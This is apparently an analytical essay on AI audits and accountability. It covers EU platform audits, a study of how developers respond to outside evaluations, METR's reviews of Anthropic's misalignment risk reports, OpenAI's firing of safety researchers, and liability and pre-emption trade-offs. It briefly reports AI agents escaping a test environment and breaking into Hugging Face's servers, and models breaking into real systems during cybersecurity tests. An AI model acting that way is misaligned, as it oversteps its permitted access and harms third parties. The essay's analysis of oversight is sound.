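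The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless it is fully positive, the auditor must recommend improvements, and the platform has a month to explain how it will carry them out or why it won't. The platform later publishes the audit and its reply. It may remove confidential material from the public version, but the Commission receives everything. As written, these rules meet every part of Bovens's definition.

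The first audits under the EU's Digital Services Act covered the 19 services the Commission designated in April 2023, and the reports came out in late 2024. Several platforms received a negative overall opinion, which requires only one failed duty. A platform with a minor fault in its complaints form could therefore receive the same overall opinion as one that had ignored a serious danger to children. Some auditors gave no conclusion on duties the Commission was already investigating, so the audits were least informative on some of the most disputed questions.

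Each audit firm had to develop its own criteria for judging algorithms. One firm might accept a platform's written plan as a reasonable way to protect teenagers from harmful videos, while another might want to see what the algorithm showed teenagers. Differences between the two firms' opinions would therefore reflect the auditors' criteria as much as the platforms' conduct.

In December 2025 the Commission imposed its first fine under the Act, €120 million, on X. It objected to the misleading design of X's paid blue checkmarks, its archive of advertisements and its limits on researchers' access to data. The Commission had its own investigators and could question X directly. It had opened the case in December 2023 and announced preliminary findings in July 2024, months before the first audits became public. The fine shows that a platform can face consequences under the Act, but it is not evidence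 that an audit led to them.

### What companies did about outside evaluations

Evaluators of frontier models often have no regulator waiting for their results. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026, is the most systematic attempt to find out whether companies act on these results anyway. Its four researchers, led by Stephen Casper, collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They then narrowed down the findings:

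| Group of findings | Number |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Findings that met the researchers' criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant findings with no specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 |

The researchers used the developers' own safety frameworks to decide what might be a hazard, so companies can't easily dismiss the 211 findings as concerns they don't share. They counted a response only if the company documented a specific step, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and credited the finding for it. They found such a response to only 25 of the 179 significant findings, or 14 per cent.

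Companies may have acted on some of the other 86 per cent of cases without saying so. If an evaluator privately warns a developer about a prompt that defeats its filter, and the developer fixes the filter before the evaluator publishes but never mentions the warning, the case counts as having no documented response. Companies have reason to keep quiet, since announcing a fix also reveals the fault. On the other hand, some of the 25 documented responses may not have worked.

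The figure is therefore a good measure of how often outsiders can tell that a company has fixed a problem, but it is a poor estimate of how often companies do so. If nobody announces a repair, a hospital choosing a model can't rely on it and a regulator can't check it.

Governments seldom intervened. The Belfer Center researchers found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had some influence on policy, but only one case led to binding action. They compared evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that AI needs similar formal procedures for responding to a finding, fixing the problem and checking the fix. The EU's platform audits already include a deadline for replying. A similar rule for frontier models could give a developer 30 days to accept a finding, dispute it or describe a fix, after which the evaluator would repeat the test.

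### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has gone further than the law requires by letting METR criticise its risk reports in public. METR is still unpaid for such work, but it accepts free use of models, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*.

In a review from May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of how staff used the models. METR objected to the survey's small sample and its wording, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on other evidence, including its own tests, and would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response, which would be a modest consequence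 of the review.

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July. It raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The public version, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), breaks the argument into numbered claims, for example that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. An outside reviewer can dispute these claims one at a time, which is harder with a general assurance that a model is safe.

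On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. After hearing Anthropic's comments, METR made only minor changes and did not change its conclusions.

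The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited abilities, rather than to safeguards or to training that had made the models trustworthy. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The report's internal version contained examples missing from the public one, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

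If the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to do great harm, the conclusion becomes less reliable as models become more capable. A large customer could ask for a new review before adopting the next model, and a legislator could ask Anthropic what it had done about its monitoring, but nobody has to ask and Anthropic does not have to answer. Neither the customer nor the legislator can see the missing examples, so they have to trust METR's reading of them.

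Readers also need to check what a review covers. The Next Web thought the most serious disclosure in the August report concerned chemical and biological weapons. For about eleven months, Anthropic had not run its filters against help with biological weapons on 133 million conversations with contractors. Anthropic reported this lapse itself, but METR's reviews of the August report covered the sections on misalignment and automated research, so someone who read only those reviews could have missed it.

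METR's access then improved. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". It also said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine. The first results, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came out on 5 November. The evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

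With deeper access, however, METR could show readers less of its evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it added a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In November, readers could see the conclusions of a much deeper investigation but little of the evidence for them, whereas in October they could see all of an argument that rested on one document.

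In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns against relying on that kind of private judgement. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, and companies don't make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or reject. If experts keep their evidence private, other researchers can't find the mistakes or develop better standards. Anthropic's concern about helping its rivals is also reasonable, particularly where the secret is how to build more capable models faster. A government body could see the unredacted evidence without publishing it. If that body could also order changes, it could impose consequences that METR can't.

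### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators can get answers from a company only if its staff feel able to give them. In early October 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) described reports that some of the allegedly shared material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

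On 9 October OpenAI said that an internal investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. OpenAI did not describe the information or say publicly what each person had done with it.

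The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

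Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can have a duty to speak to an evaluator and still send a document that company rules forbid sharing. Without seeing the messages and the rules, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI punished carelessness or candour. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) treats the case as a dispute over how staff can work with outside evaluators. Whoever is right, the dismissals damage that work, because an engineer whom METR asks about a skipped safety test now has a reason to say as little as possible. The three researchers feared that messages about their dismissal had already discouraged open disagreement inside the company.

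Before an evaluation starts, the company and the evaluator could agree in writing which staff may speak to the evaluator, what they may share and who decides in doubtful cases. Staff could not be dismissed for doing what the agreement allows, and the company could still act against anyone who leaked trade secrets. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company, but it does not list private evaluators such as METR among those recipients.

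### Audit washing

Critics use the term "audit washing" for audits that make a company look accountable without changing what it does. In *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu warned that a poorly designed audit can give false assurance about a harmful system. In *AI auditing* (2024), Birhane, Steed and colleagues looked at audits by regulators, law firms, journalists, academics, campaigners and consultants, and found that only some led to accountability, depending on their design, their methods and the institutions around them.

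On this view, a weak audit can be worse than none. A worried employer may test the CV vendor's tool, or a regulator may investigate it, if it has never been audited, but both may assume the problem has been dealt with if the vendor can point to an audit that looked only at its paperwork. HireVue's audit of its interviewing software carried this risk. Companies can also offer voluntary audits as a reason not to pass a law. Measuring how often any of this happens is hard because it requires knowing what employers and regulators would have done without the audit.

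Defenders of audits reply that published findings can change behaviour even without penalties. The best evidence in AI comes from the follow-up to *Gender Shades*, a study that exposed demographic gaps in commercial face analysis. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested systems from the three companies named in the original study, IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese firm Megvii. All three had released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women, the group with the worst results, had fallen by between 18 and 30 percentage points.

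The researchers also tested two companies that *Gender Shades* had not named. Amazon's system misclassified the gender of 31 per cent of darker-skinned women, and the system made by Kairos, a smaller firm, misclassified 23 per cent. These results make it less likely that the whole industry was improving at the same pace regardless of the audit. Five companies are too few to establish that the audit caused the improvements, and the three named firms may have worked hardest on the kind of photographs they knew the researchers would use. Buolamwini was also judging the effect of her own earlier study. Even so, the named firms made large improvements without a regulator ordering them to.

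Preparing for an outside review can also expose problems before the reviewer finds anything. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it found a fourth case in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

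Publicity worked well for *Gender Shades* because the paper applied the same test to several named companies' products and reported error rates that anyone could compare. Customers and the companies' own executives could see at once which product was worst. METR's reviews of Anthropic are far more detailed, but there are no matching reviews of Google or Meta to compare them with. The most open company may therefore receive the most criticism, while a company that gives evaluators no access leaves the press with less to report. Regulators could reduce that disadvantage by requiring every large developer to undergo the same core tests and publish the results in the same format.

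## Trade-offs between accountability and innovation

Accountability usually requires AI developers to spend time or money or give up some secrecy, so legislators often offer them something in return. A law might protect audited companies in court, free them from state rules or exempt smaller companies. Such a bargain can leave people who had no say in it worse off, such as those injured by a certified product.

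| Choice | What it gains | What it gives up | Who argues for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect certified developers in court | A reason to volunteer for audits | Compensation for some victims, and one motive for care | Some AI experts, and a group that hoped to become a certifier |
| Replace state laws with federal audits | One set of rules | The states' power to ask for more | Many technology companies |
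| Exempt smaller developers | Lower costs for new companies | Checks on small developers of dangerous models | Critics of the big laboratories, among others |
| Keep audit reports confidential | Safer trade secrets, perhaps franker staff | Outsiders' chance to check the reasoning | Business groups |
| Relax rules for supervised trials | Earlier evidence about new products | Some legal protection during the trial | Supporters of "sandboxes" |
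| Match duties to risk | Less work for low-risk products | Checks on products in the wrong tier | EU lawmakers |

### Protection in court

California's SB 813, now a voluntary framework for verifying AI systems, started as a safe harbour. Under the March 2025 version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the state's attorney general would have designated private certifiers. If a certified AI system injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have given its developer and the businesses that used it a complete defence in court, except against claims of intentional misconduct.

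The argument for this was that developers need a reason to volunteer for audits, and a company that can't predict what a jury will regard as careful may accept them in return for knowing in advance. Academics and other experts who supported the bill also thought that independent specialists could keep safety standards up to date more easily than a government agency could. The free-market Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* was more cautious, warning legislators against deciding too early what rules AI needs and who should certify compliance.

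One objection in the committee's analysis is that a liability shield would remove a reason to take care. In its example, a company buys certified self-driving software, notices serious safety problems and puts its cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not win damages from the company or the developer. Businesses would also have a reason not to look for faults, because a lawyer could use what they knew to argue that the harm was intentional.

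Suppose a developer finds a fault a month after certification, and repairing it would cost $1 million. Without the repair, there is a 5 per cent chance of injuries leading to $50 million in damages, an expected cost of $2.5 million. A developer liable for those damages would expect to save money by making the repair. One with a complete defence against liability would save $1 million by not repairing the fault, though it might still do so to protect its reputation or keep its certificate.

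In April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to a weaker protection in response to these concerns. Courts would presume that the developer of a certified system had taken due care, but victims could overcome the presumption with evidence. Other businesses would get no protection. In the example, if half of victims could overcome the presumption, the developer's expected cost would be $1.25 million, and the repair would still save it money. If only a fifth could, the expected cost would be $500,000, and the repair would no longer save money.

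Despite the change, a committee held the bill back in May 2025, according to BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service. By July 2026 the protection had nearly disappeared. Under amendments in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an audit would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. That adds little to existing law, because courts could already consider whether a company followed reasonable standards, as the Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out in 2025.

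The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, also opposed the March 2025 version of the bill, even though developers stood to benefit from its legal protection. They complained that its terms were vague and that industry was excluded from the certifying bodies. This is only one bill, but it suggests that legal protection may not be enough to draw developers into audits. The protection would also appeal most to developers who expected to be sued, and a lax certifier would grant it to them.

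### Federal audits in exchange for state laws

Pre-emption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject, is more likely to attract companies because many of them have asked for it. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Eleven months later, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which offered more in return for pre-emption. It would require large frontier developers to undergo an assessment by a licensed outside assessor every six months, and would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

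Almost every group objected to some part of the bipartisan AI bill. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that NetChoice, which represents technology companies, thought the audits could endanger trade secrets. Public Citizen, a consumer group, said the duties would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce them. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". The Alliance for Secure AI liked the audits but wanted states to keep leading.

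More than 200 state legislators from 42 states also signed a letter against the pre-emption clause, according to Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation. The sponsors then narrowed the clause in their formal bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would displace state rules on matters such as audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks but generally leave states free to regulate how people use AI. King, who supports the bill, says the change won over some critics. One lawyer who had called the draft "net-negative as written" described the FRONTIER Act as the best AI safety bill yet.

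The companies mainly argue that state laws may conflict. TechNet told California's legislators that Ohio and Connecticut were developing their own frameworks, and that developers could face technically incompatible requirements. Even compatible laws can be wasteful. If five states each required a separate $1 million audit, a developer might pay $5 million for five reports on much the same evidence.

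But states can avoid that duplication without losing their laws. Illinois already allows for federal rules that it recognises as equivalent, and states could accept each other's audits in the same way. Pre-emption would still help where two states' requirements conflicted, but it would also stop a state from requiring a stricter audit. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

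It is also hard to say which laws a narrow clause would displace. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that many state laws do not distinguish between developing AI and using it. Suppose a state requires chatbots to respond safely to suicidal users. One company might comply by adding a filter to its product, and another by retraining its model. A ban on state rules about development might block the law for the second company but not the first.

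States would give up real powers in exchange for duties that the federal government might be slow to enforce. A bill could reduce that risk by displacing state audit laws only once federal audits had begun. Congress has not yet enacted those duties. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. The Congress elected in November wants stronger rules, but Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that those rules would have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation.

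### Where to set the threshold

Most proposals spare small companies, for which an audit's fixed costs are a heavier burden. The FRONTIER Act sorts frontier developers by both revenue and spending. Two developers with similar models could fall on either side of its upper revenue threshold of $5 billion:

| | Developer just below | Developer just above |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.9 billion | $5.1 billion |
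| AI spending over three years | $12 billion | $12 billion |
| Must publish and follow a safety framework | Yes | Yes |
| Outside audit of whether it followed the framework | Yearly | Yearly |
| Licensed assessment of whether its safeguards are adequate | None | At least every six months |

If each licensed assessment cost $2 million, the larger developer would pay $4 million a year, less than 0.1 per cent of its revenue. The smaller developer could afford its assessments just as easily. Exempting the smaller developer does little for competition and means that no licensed assessor judges whether its safeguards are good enough, even if its model is the more dangerous one.

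The exemption makes more sense at the lower threshold, where a developer with $51 million in revenue would need a yearly compliance audit and one with $49 million would not. A $1 million audit would cost either company about 2 per cent of its revenue. But the bill requires audits only of companies that have also spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and the fee would be at most 0.1 per cent of that spending.

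King identifies a larger gap. Because a developer must meet both tests, a research company could spend well over $10 billion before it had any revenue and escape both the licensed assessment and the compliance audit. King would require the assessment of any frontier developer that meets either test. This seems right, since a model can be dangerous before it brings in revenue.

Officials could raise the bill's computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations could match one trained today with 10²⁶ in a little over three years, and its developer would have no duties under the bill. King suggests letting officials lower the threshold, or adding tests of a model's abilities.

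A lower threshold can cover too many companies. In October 2026 David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, objected to a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, which he thought would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley as computing use grew. Using a test of dangerous abilities instead would avoid some of this problem, but a company would have to run the test to find out whether the law applied to it.

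### Whether the rules favour incumbents

Sacks made a broader charge after Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November. Amodei proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace development as a whole. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases.

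Sacks called this "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders shape regulation for their own benefit. He argued that large laboratories could absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sold a single family of models, while companies making many small custom models could not. VandeHei and Allen replied that safety advocates had long worried about small models too, particularly those that people can download and alter.

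Sacks is right that fixed costs burden small companies more. But a business that adapts an existing model for its own customers uses a tiny fraction of the computing needed to train a frontier model, so a high computing threshold would exempt it. Sacks wrote in October that some of Anthropic's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Much of the dispute is therefore about where to set the threshold.

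Some of Amodei's terms would also be odd choices for a company seeking protection. He opposes letting developers escape liability merely by complying with AI laws, and he would let states go further than Congress. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei first called for a slowdown. A company in that position could still gain from rules that made it harder for others to catch up. Legislators can check who would pay and who would write the tests, even if they can't settle the company's motives.

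A dispute over American health AI shows why it matters who controls the tests. In December 2023, researchers from Stanford, Duke, the Mayo Clinic and elsewhere proposed a national network of laboratories to test health AI. The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include large hospital systems, Microsoft and Google, took up the idea. There was a practical case for involving big hospitals, because they have the patient records and specialists that testing requires, and a small hospital could not do the testing alone.

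Republican members of Congress objected in 2024 that such laboratories could have conflicts of interest and favour established companies. For example, a hospital that sells its own scan-reading system could, when testing a start-up's rival product, learn how it works, choose unusually hard cases or delay the test. The coalition's draft rules required laboratories to disclose conflicts of interest, but disclosure would not give the start-up another assessor. It would be better for hospitals to supply records to a laboratory that has no product to sell. The danger is real, but the objection is not evidence that any laboratory treated a start-up unfairly.

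Large companies can also gain influence by taking part when officials write the rules. In August 2026 the White House agreed with leading developers on a voluntary framework for testing models before release, but did not plan to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source laboratories feared customers would prefer "government-approved" models from the big companies. Publishing the criteria would let smaller developers prepare for the tests or challenge them.

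Auditors can also be suspected of supporting rules that benefit them. Fathom, the group that sponsored SB 813, hoped to become a certifier under the bill and thought only a handful of organisations would qualify. Its expertise may have improved the bill, but it also had an interest in strict entry requirements that it could meet.

### What to publish

A full audit report lets outsiders check the auditor's reasoning, but it may help competitors and lawyers. Employees may tell an auditor less if they expect their words to appear in the press or in court. Several business groups, in a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, want auditors to keep proprietary information confidential unless the law requires disclosure.

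In June 2026, Anthropic proposed federal rules that would allow more openness. Evaluators would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish nearly anything, including complaints about the evaluated company's redactions or its behaviour during the review. Two Californian bills on companion chatbots, as they stood in July, relied more on officials and would let the attorney general pass specified information from audit reports to other agencies and public prosecutors.

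American aviation offers a way to protect candour without hiding findings. Pilots can report mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, while the National Transportation Safety Board publishes its accident reports. Lawyers suing for damages can use the investigators' factual records as evidence, but not the Board's final reports. An AI auditor could similarly keep interview notes and employees' names private while publishing its methods, its conclusions and any serious fault that remained unrepaired.

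Confidentiality is easier to justify for an employee's account of an argument with a manager than for the fact that a filter was switched off. The employee may never tell the auditor about the argument without a promise of privacy, but the auditor should be able to find the filter's status in the logs. Customers need to know that status, and publishing it would do little to make employees less candid. If publication would help an attacker, the auditor could wait until the company had fixed the fault.

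### When there is no trade-off

An audit can save a company money by catching a fault that would have forced it to withdraw a product. Suppose a product would earn $2 million a week, and an audit costs $1 million and delays the launch by six weeks. The audit then costs the company $13 million, including lost earnings. If a serious fault would take the product off sale for a year, at a cost of $104 million, the audit pays for itself when it has at least a 12.5 per cent chance of preventing that withdrawal.

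Few audits are likely to meet that test. If one product in five had a fault serious enough to force a withdrawal, and auditors caught half of those faults, an audit would have a 10 per cent chance of preventing a withdrawal. But if the auditor worked alongside the developers and did not delay the launch, the cost would fall to $1 million, and a chance of less than 1 per cent would justify it. The timing of an audit can therefore affect its total cost more than the fee does.

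This calculation leaves out injuries to customers. Liability makes the company count them, which is another reason to be wary of safe harbours.

### Sandboxes and risk tiers

A regulatory sandbox lets a company try out a product under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with certain rules relaxed. The start-up with a chest-scan reader could run a trial in two hospitals, with doctors checking every result, before paying for a full assessment. The regulator would learn what evidence to ask for, and the start-up would learn whether its product worked.

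Sandboxes differ in what they relax. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that follow the agreed plan in good faith face no administrative fines for breaking the Act during the trial, but they remain liable for harm to others. The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in 2025, would let AI companies apply for two-year waivers from federal regulations, renewable for up to ten years in total. The Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* calls this a mechanism for broad deregulation. A ten-year waiver would be hard to describe as a trial, since many AI products would be launched and withdrawn in that time.

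Risk tiers lower costs for many more companies than sandboxes do, because each company can look up its duties without applying for a place. The EU requires little of a spam filter and much more of a hiring tool. But lawmakers have to decide in advance which uses are dangerous, and companies have a reason to describe their products as belonging to a lower tier. Regulators can discover unpredicted risks in a sandbox, but only in the few products they have the staff to supervise. The companies admitted may also gain an advantage over rivals that were not.

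Tiers therefore work better for familiar products, and sandboxes for new ones whose risks are unclear. Regulators could publish what they learn from each sandbox trial and use it to revise the tiers. The start-up's rivals would then benefit from its trial too, and the next maker of a scan reader would know what evidence to prepare.
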